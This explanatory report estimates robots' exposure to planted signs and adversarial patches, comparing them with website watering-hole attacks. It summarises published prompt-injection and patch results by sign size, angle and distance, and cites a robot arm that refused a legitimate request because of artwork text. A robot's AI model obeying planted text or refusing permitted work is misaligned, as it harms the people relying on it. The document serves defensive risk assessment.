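# Signs and objects that affect every robot entering a space: estimating and reducing the exposure

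## What a location-bound attack is and which robots it can reach

In a location-bound attack, someone leaves a printed sign, a label or some other object where robots will perceive it, and the robots that come by act wrongly because of it. In a hypothetical hospital, a delivery robot carrying medicines stops in a corridor because its camera picks up a notice on the wall. Ten minutes later, a cleaning robot from another company stops at the same spot. The person who put up the notice may have left the building the day before, and may not have known that the hospital owned a cleaning robot. The example assumes that the robots act on the words they see, but there is public evidence of this for very few working robots.

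Three properties define the attack. It stays in one place, so it reaches only robots that go there. It keeps working after the attacker puts up the object and leaves. It stops any robot whose software responds to the notice, whoever owns the robot. The object is a *planted sign*, whether it is a sheet of paper, a sticker or something bulkier. A *pass* is one trip by one robot past the sign, so a robot that uses the corridor twenty times a day makes twenty passes. An *affected pass* is one on which the robot does what the attacker wanted.

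An ordinary obstruction, such as a trolley parked across the corridor, also stops every robot, but it falls outside the definition because the robots are right to stop. Harmless writing can also mislead a robot when there is no attacker. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm guided by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. In a companion trial, the arm moved a toy despite a genuine handwritten warning that its paint was wet. These two demonstrations show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often.

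### A sign left behind and a sign held up

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, illustrate a more targeted attack. A police officer sends a drone after a getaway car, and someone on the ground holds up a sign with other orders. That person has picked the drone and the moment. In the researchers' threat model the attacker also knows what task the robot has and what standing instructions its model received, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. One way to deliver the message is a removable display, which the attacker blanks afterwards so that no evidence remains. (The other is to own a rooftop and leave the message there for a drone to see, which is already close to a location-bound attack.)

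Someone who leaves a sign behind gives up most of these advantages. The robots that pass will be on different errands, approach from different angles and may run models the attacker has never tried, so the sign is likely to fail more often per robot. A cleaner can also find it, and an investigator can photograph it. In return, the attacker can target every robot that passes with no further effort. The risk from a planted sign therefore depends on how much robot traffic the place has, whereas the risk from a held-up sign depends on whether a particular robot is worth somebody's trouble. A low-value robot on a busy route may be more exposed to planted signs than a valuable one that rarely leaves its room.

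### Two ways for a sign to mislead a machine

A planted sign can carry words that a model follows, or a pattern that makes a model see wrongly.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attack by words, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads as data, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The idea comes from chatbots and assistants that read web pages and documents. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) applies it to robots. In a direct injection, the attacker alters the task before it reaches the robot, for example by breaking into the queue that hands out jobs. In an indirect injection, the task arrives unaltered, but the robot's perception system reads the attacker's text on a counter, appliance or wall and passes it to the model along with everything else the robot has observed. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) uses the term "indirect environmental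 jailbreak" for a related case, in which such text gets a robot past its safety rules without any interaction between attacker and robot. It also notes that many prompts devised against chatbots are too long to fit on the available wall.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 recorded attacks, argues that the robot reads the sign correctly but gives it authority over something that only the user should decide. A filter for malicious wording will therefore not be enough, because even a polite sentence can do the damage if the model lets it override the task.

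An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err, and it usually means nothing to people. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) traces the research to 2017 and 2018, when researchers fooled image classifiers with printed patches and altered stop signs. The patch causes an error in perception, so the robot misidentifies what it sees. It must keep working as the robot moves and as the distance, angle and light change, and Liu and colleagues judge the real-world evidence for such attacks weaker than the digital evidence. Half of the attacks in their survey target perception and sensors, though they warn that the number of papers reflects researchers' attention, not danger.

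### What robots take from a scene

What a robot's software does with an image determines which of these signs matter. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of machine, although one robot can combine several.

**Floor markers and stored maps.** Amazon describes two warehouse robots, Hercules and Titan, that find their position by reading barcodes stuck to the floor and follow paths set by a central controller. A notice on the wall cannot affect this navigation because no part of it turns words into movement. A false or displaced marker might, but the robots work in fenced areas that only authorised specialists may enter, so an attacker would have to be an insider or get past the fence. Other robots use a stored map. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* describes delivery robots that map a hospital's floors and then find their own way. Writing cannot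 redirect a robot that only compares its surroundings with a map, but an object that changes how those surroundings appear to its sensors could cause an error in its estimated position.

**Trained object detectors.** A detector is a network that sorts what it sees into a fixed list of things, such as people, carts and doors. Hercules also has this kind of vision, using a forward-facing 3D camera to tell people from shelving and other robots. Proteus, a newer Amazon robot, works without floor stickers or fences and uses sensors to avoid what is in front of it. An adversarial patch could make a detector miss an object or report one that is absent. A flat printed patch should have less effect on a robot that also has lidar, which measures distance with laser light and so still captures the true shape of the scene. A detector cannot act on written orders. Even a robot that reads text may use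 it very narrowly. Amazon's Cardinal arm, for example, reads the label on a package to choose the right cart. Based on that description, a false label could send a package to the wrong place but could not give the arm a new job.

Some robots decide what to do next using a **vision-language planner**, a model that takes images and text and answers in text. In the experiments of Samarakoon and colleagues, the model received a sorting command and a photograph of a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets. It had to return the item to pick, the basket to put it in and a list of steps. A paper note on the table was sometimes enough to change the answer. Planners are the natural target for written signs because they are built to read and follow instructions, but patches can affect them too. A sign cannot give a robot new abilities. When engineers at Boston Dynamics connected a Google planning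 model to Spot, their four-legged robot, they gave it a short list of tools: go to a location, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, put it down. With those tools, a misled planner could do little more than fetch the wrong thing or go to the wrong room. A longer tool list gives an attacker more to misuse. Gemini Robotics ER 2, presented as a "high-level brain" for robots in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), can also call web search and any function that a developer defines.

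**Vision-language-action models** turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: an encoder that converts the image into features, a language model that combines the features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motion. Adversarial images enter mainly through the encoder, and the language model has known weaknesses, including prompt injection, so both kinds of sign are a threat in principle. A planner produces a plan in words that other software can check before the robot moves, but many action models do not. Their errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong movement changes the camera view on which the next movement is based. A sign affects neither planners nor action models if it stays out of the camera's view or the camera cannot resolve it.

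Hansen and Xu describe a planner that breaks a job into steps and hands each movement to an action model. A planted sign could mislead a robot built this way at either stage.

### Which of these robots are at work

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Amazon had deployed its millionth robot by July 2025. These figures don't show how many robots can read, and a large fleet that follows floor stickers adds nothing to the exposure to written signs.

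At least one mobile robot sold to customers uses vision-language models. Boston Dynamics has built Google's Gemini models into the inspection software it sells for Spot, and press coverage on the company's site names AB InBev, Cargill and Michelin among the users. The work is largely visual, and Google DeepMind (2026) gives reading thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses as a central use. A planted sign beside a gauge might therefore corrupt the inspection report without changing Spot's usual route. This could be serious in a chemical plant, but it is a different failure from a robot acting on instructions written on a sign.

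In a demonstration, Spot tidied a living room by following handwritten instructions on a whiteboard, with the planning model in charge. Its engineers call this "an experimental step and not a hardened application". The whiteboard was the intended way to give Spot its tasks, which is a security problem because a whiteboard carries no proof of who wrote on it. Since July 2026, any developer has been able to build a similar system on Gemini Robotics ER 2.

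Robots in hospitals and on sidewalks are at an earlier stage. Diligent Robotics makes Moxi, a delivery robot with an arm that works in more than 25 American hospitals. In October 2025 the company said it was still developing an end-to-end action model for Moxi (Diligent Robotics, 2025). By August 2026 a new version was on its way to customers with what the company calls a robotic world model, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). The company's claims for the new version are about crowded hallways, elevator doors and recovery from mishaps. Nurses give Moxi orders on a touchscreen on its chest, and these accounts don't mention it obeying posted notices. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on sidewalks and bought Diligent in January 2026, is adding foundation models to its navigation software, according to *Robotics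 and Edge AI*, a page by its supplier NVIDIA. If the two fleets come to share models, a sign that works on one may work on the other.

Li and colleagues write that the use of vision-language-action models is "rapidly expanding" beyond the laboratory, but some of their examples are still in progress. Developers are building such systems for cars, and researchers are exploring them for surgery and the care of the elderly. As of October 2026, very few deployed robots are publicly known to take instructions from text they happen to see. Among the machines described here, only Spot is known to have done so, and only in a demonstration. Makers seldom publish how their models treat text in view, so this small number offers limited reassurance, and someone responsible for a building has to ask the supplier.

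*LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) points out that today's signs are designed for people and don't indicate whether a robot may handle an object or where it should charge. It proposes a system of signs for robots, in eight categories. Such signs would be useful, but robots would have to obey them, so a forged sign would work unless the robot could check whether it was genuine.

### From attack success rate to exposure

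Published tests report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker's aim was met. Samarakoon and colleagues ran each combination of note, command, table layout and model ten times. With s = 1 for a trial in which the model chose the item and basket that the attacker wanted, and s = 0 otherwise, the rate for one combination is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10.

Averaged over all twenty notes it came to 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

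These rates come from models answering questions about photographs, with no robot arm moving, so they don't show what share of passing robots will go wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot must accept the malicious aim, form a plan that serves it and be physically able to carry the plan out, and that tests which stop at the first step overstate the danger. The robot must also be able to read the sign. *When Prompts Control Robots* skipped that step by feeding the attacker's text straight to the model, without a camera, so it treats its rates as an upper bound. Some successes would also have happened without the sign. In one driving test by Burbano and colleagues, an open model called InternVL gave the answer the attacker wanted in 51% of cases with the sign and 33% without it, so the sign accounts for at most about 18 points.

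For a real place it is better to split the question. The *reading share* is the share of passes in which the robot's camera and model can make out the sign. The *compliance rate* is the share of those legible passes in which the robot acts on it. An attack success rate from a test with a clearly visible sign is a first guess at the compliance rate and says nothing about the reading share. Two more quantities come from the place itself: how many passes each robot model makes per day, and how many days the sign stays up. The exposure is then

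**expected affected passes = the sum, over all robot models, of passes per day × days in place × reading share × compliance rate.**

The sum runs over models because the last two factors differ widely between them. A warehouse robot that navigates by floor stickers has a compliance rate of zero for written signs, so it adds nothing to the total, however often it passes. The days in place are the same for every model, so halving them halves the total. The result is an average, and the actual outcome can be far from it because robots that run the same model tend to fail on the same sign. A given sign may therefore affect nearly all of that model's legible passes or almost none.

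## How the attack compares with watering-hole attacks on websites

In a watering-hole attack, an intruder compromises a website that the intended victims visit and attacks their devices when they arrive. RSA, an American security company, introduced the name in a blog post in July 2012. The name refers to predators that wait for prey where it drinks. A planted sign works on the same principle, but investigators have studied website attacks for much longer. In a few cases they have counted the visitors and victims, which nobody appears to have done for planted signs outside experiments.

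A typical attack has five steps:

1. The attacker learns or guesses which websites the victims use, such as a trade association's site or a professional forum.
2. The attacker breaks into one of these sites and adds a short piece of code to its pages, which look the same as before.
3. The code checks each visitor's operating system, browser version, language or network address. Visitors who don't qualify see the ordinary page.
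4. Visitors who do qualify receive an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Often they don't have to click on anything.
5. The exploit installs a program that gives the attacker continuing access to the device.

Real campaigns leave out some of these steps. Some attack every visitor, and others steal what they want within minutes and keep no access.

### What happened in documented campaigns

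RSA coined the term "watering hole" for a spying campaign it called VOHO, which ran in June and July 2012. Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, identified several of the compromised websites from access logs that Google happened to have stored. They included the sites of a Maryland county government, a Massachusetts bank, the Carter Center and Radio Free Europe. All silently sent visitors to a Toronto curling website, where the attackers kept their exploits.

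In *The VOHO Campaign*, RSA researcher Elisan describes how the attackers filtered these visitors. Their scripts checked for Windows and Internet Explorer, looked for three brands of antivirus software and compared the computer's language with a list of eight. If the exploit worked, it installed a remote-control program disguised as an antivirus update. The program restarted whenever the user logged in, and it disabled the Windows feature that restores a computer to an earlier state.

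RSA counted 32,160 computers, at 731 organisations, that the compromised sites had redirected. Of these, 3,934 (12%) downloaded the exploit files. RSA took the download as evidence that the attack had succeeded, so the number of infections is an estimate. The 12% corresponds roughly to reading share × compliance rate for a planted sign, because it excludes both the visitors whose software didn't suit the attack and those on whom the attack failed. The figure shouldn't be applied to robots, because it depends on how many people were using vulnerable versions of Internet Explorer and Java in the summer of 2012.

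A campaign in January 2013 relied more on the choice of website. The attackers targeted iPhoneDevSDK, a forum for iPhone app developers. They took over one administrator's account and added code to the forum's design template, according to the owner's statement in MacRumors' *iPhoneDevSDK Details What Led to Apple, Facebook Hacking* (2013). Apple employees were among the victims. Facebook (2013) said that a handful of its staff had picked up malware from a developer website, even though their laptops were fully patched and ran current antivirus software. The total number of victims is uncertain, but Sean (2013), in *Timeline*, a post for the security company F-Secure, repeats a Reuters source's claim that the same malware had infected hundreds of companies.

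Sean also guesses that such a forum was attractive because its visitors mostly used Macs, which had about 15% of the general market but perhaps 85% among developers in Silicon Valley. An exploit for Macs could therefore have worked on most of the forum's visitors, but on only a minority of visitors to an average website. Similarly, in a building whose robots all come from one maker, an attacker's sign needs to mislead only one model.

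In 2019, Google described a small group of hacked websites that attacked iPhones indiscriminately. Beer (2019), a Google security researcher, estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors per week, though the number of infected phones could be much smaller. The attackers had exploits for almost every version from iOS 10 to the latest iOS 12, which suggests at least two years of sustained work. The malware could copy private messages and photos and track the phone's location, but it did not survive a restart (*Google researchers reveals iOS's exploit chains*, 2019).

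In November 2026, the French security company Sekoia described a more recent case. It linked the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) reports that the attackers controlled the tracking script of Plerdy, a Ukrainian web analytics company, for a week from 27 August. Thousands of websites load that script. Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* (2026) reports that hundreds of sites were exposed and that Sekoia did not say how many phones were compromised.

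In this campaign, the attackers' server chose an exploit to match each visitor's phone and browser, and the Android exploit stopped if it was running on one particular Samsung model, according to Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine’s Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026). This filtering selected devices, but not necessarily particular people. Sekoia could not tell whether the attackers wanted the visitors of specific websites or every unpatched phone they could reach.

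### A stage-by-stage comparison

| Stage | Watering-hole attack | Location-bound attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the place | The attacker finds out which websites the victims use. | The attacker finds out where robots go, sometimes just by watching. |
| Getting in | The attacker breaks into the site, or into a service whose code the site loads. | The attacker needs physical access, which is easy on a sidewalk and harder in a fenced warehouse. |
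| Selecting victims | The site can treat each visitor differently. | Every robot meets the same sign. |
| Attacking | An exploit uses a flaw in particular versions of a program. | Words or a pattern mislead a model, which may or may not act on them. |
| After the visit | The device may stay infected. | The robot usually leaves the sign behind. |
| Investigating | The site's owner may have access logs. | There may be no record of which robots passed or what they saw. |
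| Cleaning up | The owner can restore a clean copy of the page. | Someone has to notice the sign and have the authority to remove it. |

Both attacks exploit trust in a place. In most of these web campaigns, the victim's trust in the site only brought a browser to the page, and the attack then relied on a software flaw. A written sign can work without such a flaw if the robot's model gives the sign's words too much authority.

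The closest web parallel is therefore a campaign that used persuasion. In August 2025, AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29* reported that APT29 had been redirecting visitors from legitimate websites to fake security checks. The attackers wanted visitors to use Microsoft's own sign-in process to authorise a device that the attackers controlled. The victims' software worked as designed, but the victims followed an instruction because it appeared in a place they had no reason to doubt. A planner that follows a planted sign fails in a similar way.

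Both kinds of attack often affect bystanders, such as the cleaning robot in the hypothetical hospital. Will Gragido of RSA told the trade publication eWeek that the VOHO attackers were "casting a wide net", hoping to catch some relevant organisations. The 2026 campaign reached the website of an Australian medical clinic. Sekoia suspected, with low confidence, that the attackers were targeting specific individuals there, but the clinic's other patients would have visited the same pages.

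The two kinds of attack now differ less in what happens after the visit. VOHO's malware was meant to stay on the computer. DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit that the 2026 attackers built on, steals data within minutes and then removes its traces, according to The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026). On the phones in the Sekoia case, a restart could stop the malicious activity, but another visit to a compromised site could expose an unpatched phone again, as Gulf News' *Hackers target iPhone, Android users through compromised websites* points out. A robot that passes the same sign every hour is also exposed repeatedly, but restarting it doesn't help while the sign is still up. If the robot has a memory or shares a map with others, the effect may also last after it leaves.

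Repeat visits also affect the count. RSA counted computers, because a computer with lasting malware is one victim however often its owner returns to the site. The exposure formula for planted signs counts passes. If ten office computers each load a page twenty times a day, the attacker gets at most ten infections, but ten robots that each pass a sign twenty times a day make 200 passes, any of which can go wrong. VOHO's figures would therefore be a poor guide to the size of a robot incident even if the technology were the same.

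### Whether a sign can select its victims

A web attacker has reason to filter visitors, because an exploit for the wrong browser fails and every unnecessary victim adds a chance of discovery. The 2025 campaign filtered partly at random, redirecting only about 10% of visitors, and set a cookie to avoid redirecting the same person twice. An investigator who visited the site once would probably have seen nothing unusual.

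Unlike a compromised website, which can deliver an attack only to selected visitors, a paper sign shows the same text to every robot that sees it. An attacker could come closest to this selectivity by addressing the text to one model or one task, so that only some of the robots act on it.

Addressing a model by name might have some effect, as experiments have found that models favour text bearing their own name. But this preference does not stop other models from following the instructions. The attacker would also have to know which model a robot runs, which can change with a software update.

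Signs can affect some models more than others even when nobody intends it. The notes that Samarakoon and colleagues tested seldom worked on the Qwen model, but worked about equally often on GPT-4o and Gemini. An attacker could have used them to mislead robots running GPT-4o while mostly sparing those running Qwen, but would have misled robots running Gemini at least as often. These are averages over all the notes. A particular note might separate the models better, but an attacker would have to test it on each model to find out. Adversarial patches present the same difficulty, because a pattern computed against one vision model may or may not work on another.

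Selecting robots by task looks more promising for the attacker, because a sign can misuse only the abilities that a robot already has. However, this doesn't separate robots by owner. Two companies' delivery robots in one hospital do much the same errands, so a sign aimed at one company's deliveries would probably affect both.

The other robots may also respond to text that doesn't concern them. The robot arm misled by an artwork responded to words that nobody had addressed to it. A sign meant for one robot could make another stop or refuse to do its work, and for a hospital that might be as bad as the effect the attacker intended.

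On a compromised website, the filter hides the attack from most of the people who might report it. A sign would be in plain view even if it selected its targets well, and any member of staff who read text addressed to a machine would have a reason to ask who put it there.

Electronic displays are a partial exception. An attacker who controlled one could change the message depending on who was passing, or blank it afterwards, as in the held-up display that Burbano and colleagues consider. In this respect, a building's own information screens are more like websites than paper notices, and their operators can protect them in the same way, with access controls, logs and a clean copy of the content.

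An exposure estimate should count every robot that passes, including those whose owners would not interest an attacker. It can exclude a fleet if its robots cannot read signs or if tests show that they do not act on them.

### Which defences carry over

Protecting the visiting device works against both attacks, because the protection travels with the device. In the 2026 campaign, every flaw the attackers used already had a fix, so up-to-date phones were safe on all the compromised websites. Similarly, a robot that reliably ignores orders on walls would be safe from this attack in any building.

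Updates protect robots less well than they protect computers. An update can completely remove the software flaw that an exploit needs. A model that reads text and follows instructions is doing what its makers built it to do, so a new version may obey planted signs less often without ignoring them all. Even on the web, updates aren't sufficient, since Facebook's laptops were fully patched when they were compromised. A supplier's assurance that a robot runs the latest software isn't evidence that the robot resists planted signs unless someone has tested that version with them.

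Limiting what a victim can do also helps protect robots, even when nobody has noticed the attack. Sean advised developers to keep the machine with access to important systems separate from the one they use for casual browsing. The equivalent for a robot is to give it few tools and prevent anything it reads along the way from triggering the sensitive ones. AWS advises verifying a request to authorise a device before approving it. Similarly, a robot can ask for confirmation through a channel that a piece of paper cannot imitate, such as the system that gave it the job.

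Warning other people matters at least as much in a building as on the web, where the record is poor. The administrator of iPhoneDevSDK said that neither Facebook nor anyone else had contacted the forum, which learned of the breach from a news article. When Elisan's team tried to notify about 1,000 VOHO victims, some didn't respond, while others were curious or panicked, and law enforcement officials complained that they should have been told first. In October 2026, researchers found malicious code loading on at least 6,600 genuine websites, and ETV Bharat's *Hackers Use Spyware Ads* (2026) reports that there were too many owners to warn easily. A building has far fewer parties, so they can realistically agree in advance who tells whom. Without such an agreement, a robot company might correct its own machine but leave the sign on the wall, where it could affect the next company's robot.

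An attack in a corridor is harder to investigate than one on a website. Krebs on Security could reconstruct much of VOHO because a web server had recorded each visit. In a building, the best evidence may be the robots' camera images and records of their decisions. But each fleet's operator holds only its own robots' records, and some robots may not keep images at all.

Another web defence is to block or disrupt the domains to which compromised websites send their visitors. VOHO's compromised websites all sent visitors to the same curling site, so blocking that one address would have protected an organisation's staff on all of them. In 2025, Amazon worked with other providers to disrupt the domains that APT29 was using, although the attackers registered new ones. This defence has no equivalent for paper signs, because they have no shared server and each one has to be removed separately.

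The lack of a server also means that the attacker can't end the attack remotely. The intruder at iPhoneDevSDK did this on 30 January 2013, before the forum's owners knew about the attack. A person who has left a paper sign in a hospital has to go back for it or leave it there as evidence.

Cleaning up after a malicious sign is simpler in one way than cleaning up after a watering-hole attack, because there is usually no malware to remove from the robots. Deciding what to take down is harder. A website's owner can compare the live page with a stored copy and delete whatever doesn't match, but few corridors have a list of the notices that belong there. In a shared building, the landlord, the tenant and the cleaning contractor may each assume that a strange notice belongs to someone else, so how long it stays up depends largely on whether one of them has the job of checking.

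## Counting the robots that pass and can read the sign

The exposure formula starts with the number of times per day that robots pass a particular spot. This number can vary within a building. For example, a hospital may own four delivery robots, none of which ever enters the east wing. To count passes, an assessor can draw a line across the floor plan wherever a sign might hang and count how often a robot crosses it. The assessor then estimates the reading share, because many robots will pass too quickly, too far away or at too sharp an angle to read the sign.

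### Sources for a traffic count

The best source is usually the fleet software's log of each robot's position. The operator can lay the tracks over the floor plan and count how often they cross a chosen line. A robot waiting on the line may seem to cross it several times because its estimated position wobbles, so crossings within a minute or so of each other should count as one pass. Recording the direction of travel also helps, because a robot with only a forward-facing camera sees a notice that faces along the corridor on just one of its two trips, out or back. Both trips are passes, so the reading share for that notice can't be much above half.

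A fleet log covers only one owner's robots. Lift and door records can cover other owners' robots, because many robots call a lift or open a door electronically and leave an entry each time. A robot that presses the button with an arm, or follows a person in, leaves no entry. A lift record also shows the floor where the robot got out, but not which way it went.

If there are no usable records, a person with a tally sheet can watch the spot for a day. This also counts robots that nobody in the building knew about, such as one sent in at lunchtime by a caterer's delivery service. The robots' working day may be long, so an observer who leaves at five o'clock would miss any dinner deliveries. Serve Robotics (2026) reports that on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, 792 of its sidewalk and hospital robots were making deliveries and were available for a total of 9,809 hours, or about 12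 hours each.

One day is also a small sample. If robots arrive at random and the true average is 100 passes a day, chance will produce counts between about 80 and 120 on most days. Weekends and holidays can make a much larger difference. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Starship, another sidewalk delivery company, got only about seven months of work a year from its robots on American campuses. Multiplying one October day's count there by 365 would have considerably overestimated the year's traffic.

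Counts also go out of date quickly. In NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company's chief executive says that daily deliveries through two newer partners, DoorDash and Grubhub, more than tripled within one quarter. Routing software can also move traffic from one aisle to another without changing the number of robots. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) describes DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates Amazon's warehouse robots and should make their travel 10% more efficient. It would be sensible to repeat the count after a change like that.

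### Passes, robots and owners

Suppose one company owns three delivery robots that each pass a hospital lift 30 times a day, and another company owns one cleaning robot that passes it twice a day. Together, the two companies' four robots pass the lift 92 times a day.

The exposure formula uses the 92 passes. The number of robots determines how many machines someone has to inspect after an incident, since each may have kept a false map entry or instruction. The number of owners determines how many companies need a warning and how many sets of logs an investigator must request.

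Entering the number of robots (four) instead of the number of passes (92) would make the exposure look 23 times smaller than it is. Reporting 92 "victims" after an incident would be equally misleading, because there are only four robots. If the sign stays up for a second day, the number of passes doubles, but there are still four robots and two owners. Taking the cleaning robot out of service would barely change the number of passes, but it would leave only one company to deal with.

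### Where traffic concentrates

Robots working in different parts of a building pass through the same few points. If a hospital has eight upper-floor wards, each with 25 robot passes a day, and all the robots use a single lift, the spot in front of the lift gets 200 passes a day, eight times as many as any ward corridor. Automatic doors between departments also concentrate robot traffic.

Charging docks also concentrate traffic, but usually from a single fleet. Serve is moving towards what it calls microdepots, small bases for charging, staging and maintaining robots close to where they work, according to NewsBreak. Every robot based at a microdepot has to pass the same few metres of pavement on its way out and back. Robots from unrelated companies can share a lift or a street corner, so a sign there affects more owners.

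Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April that Starship's robots made more than 125,000 road crossings a day. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* gives a fleet of more than 3,000 robots, or about 40 crossings per robot per day. Someone assessing a neighbourhood should therefore start with the corners that the robots can't avoid.

Robots also tend to wait at lifts, doors and crossings. A robot that drives past a notice may have it in legible range for two seconds, while one that waits 30 seconds for a lift has 15 times as long to read it, provided its camera faces the notice. These places can therefore raise both the number of passes and the reading share, and an average for the whole building would hide this.

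### What operators publish about their fleets

Operators publish totals for whole networks, and these are a poor substitute for a local count.

Amazon says it has a million warehouse robots across more than 300 facilities, an average of at most about 3,300 per site. Individual sites could be far from that average. The total also includes robots that follow floor markers, and written signs can't affect those robots.

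Hospital fleets are much smaller. In January, Serve Robotics (2026) reported nearly 100 Moxi robots in over 25 hospital facilities, or about four per hospital. The number of hospitals had reached 27 by the third-quarter call. A hospital may have more robots than this, because these figures leave out cleaning robots and other makers' delivery robots.

The reported size of a sidewalk fleet can be much larger than the number of robots working. Serve Robotics (2026) reported about 2,000 deployed robots in 44 cities for the first quarter of 2026, but only 812 were making deliveries on an average day. That is an average of about 18 working robots per city, compared with 45 if the whole fleet is counted. The 18 include some hospital robots, so the number working on sidewalks is even lower.

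Multiplying Starship's 3,000 robots by 12 or 15 deliveries a day could also overestimate the traffic, by a factor of six or more. Those rates come from a senior vice president, who told Axios that a robot doing 15 deliveries a day all year is a better business than one doing 12 or 13 for half the year. But the company also gives lifetime totals of about 200 million road crossings and 10 million deliveries, or 20 crossings per delivery. At that rate, 125,000 crossings a day correspond to roughly 6,250 deliveries, or about two per robot. The gap may come from idle robots, from a change in the number of crossings per delivery, or from the executive describing a busy robot rather than an average one.

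Starship is also changing where it operates. In April it served more than 65 American campuses, but in June Starship Technologies (2026) said it would wind down its American campus business and concentrate on delivering groceries and hot food in cities. A university that relied on the older figure might count robots that have left and miss those of a company that replaced Starship.

There appears to be no public count of the robots in any single warehouse, hospital or neighbourhood in these networks, or of how often they pass a particular door. The International Federation of Robotics' shipment figures don't include either count. A site manager has to ask the operators for logs or count the robots as they pass.

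### How large a sign has to appear

A robot that passes a sign may still be unable to read it. The most detailed measurements come from Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They placed written signs in two simulators, Embodied City for streets and Habitat for interiors, and asked ten vision-language models to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate. They then put a camera on a small ground vehicle and sent its images to a server, where one of six models chose the next action from a short list that included turning left and stopping.

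A trial counted as a success if the model's answer contained a target word from the sign. This could overstate the success rate, because an answer that mentioned the word but declined to act on it would also have counted. The researchers also selected text and positions that worked well, so an ordinary attacker's sign might succeed less often.

To test size, they varied how much of the image the sign's carrier filled. The carrier is the object that bears the text, such as a paper bag or a poster. The results for two of the models show how suddenly success can collapse:

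| Model and simulator | 13% of the image | 9% | 5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, outdoors | 92% | 92% | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, indoors | 98% | 98% | 73% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outdoors | 72% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, indoors | 98% | 88% | 31% | 0% |

Outdoors, GPT-4o followed most signs at a size of 5% but almost none at 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, needed a much larger sign. One passing robot could therefore read a sign that another could not read from the same distance, even if both models were equally likely to obey signs they can read.

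These success rates combine reading and obeying, but division can roughly separate the two. If every sign was legible at 13% of the image, and a model obeys the signs it can read equally often at any size, then dividing the success rate at a smaller size by the rate at 13% gives the share of signs the model can read at that smaller size. For GPT-4o outdoors, this share is 84/92, or 91%, at 5% of the image and 8/92, or 9%, at 3%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 22/72, or 31%, at 9% of the image and zero below that. The second assumption may not hold, since a model might give larger text more weight. Still, the division prevents the common mistake of counting poor legibility twice by treating GPT-4o's 8% success rate as a compliance rate and multiplying it by a low reading share.

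### Angle, distance and movement

Robots seldom view a sign head-on. In the outdoor simulator, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o stayed at 92% when the camera viewed the sign from 20 degrees to the side, then fell to 74% at 45 degrees and 61% at 60 degrees. On the real vehicle, it fell from 93% head-on to 69% at 45 degrees and 12% at 60 degrees. Ling and colleagues' vehicle results at 60 degrees range from 3% to 31% across the six models, although they describe the attack as highly robust to the viewing angle. The results at steep angles matter most for a robot that passes a notice on a side wall.

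Tilting the text within the image also reduced success. At 45 degrees, GPT-4o's success rate in the outdoor simulator was 43%. Ten volunteers still gave the same images full marks for legibility, so a model may not be able to read a sign that people find readable. The volunteers' ratings matched the model's results better for small signs, with the average rating dropping from 5 to 2 out of 5 as the carrier shrank from 13% to 3% of the image.

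In the vehicle tests, GPT-4o's success rate fell with distance, from 93% at 1 m to 82% at 3 m, 70% at 4 m and 36% at 5 m. Rough ground shook the camera and lowered the rate from 93% on smooth indoor floors to 78% on brick and stone and 30% on uneven grass. Darkness made little difference to this model, which had a rate of 98% by day and 95% at nine in the evening. All else being equal, a larger share of passing robots should be able to read a sign in a hospital corridor than on a broken pavement, and switching off the lights at night won't protect the corridor.

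The researchers acknowledge that they ran the vehicle tests in fairly controlled surroundings. These percentages don't account for the people, beds and trolleys that block the view in a real corridor.

### Patches can work at a smaller size

An adversarial patch can affect a robot without being read, so the size limits for text may not apply. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested patches on vision-language-action models that control robot arms. The patches draw the model's attention away from the gripper and the object it should grasp. In simulation, OpenVLA, an openly available model, failed 70–80% of its tasks when the patch filled 2% of the view, 80–90% at 3%, and all of them at 5%.

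OpenVLA failed 23% of the tasks with no patch, so a patch at 2% added roughly 50 percentage points to the failure rate. A random pattern, not designed to mislead the model, raised the failure rate to nearly 50%. A robot that makes mistakes near a colourful poster is therefore not good evidence of an attack.

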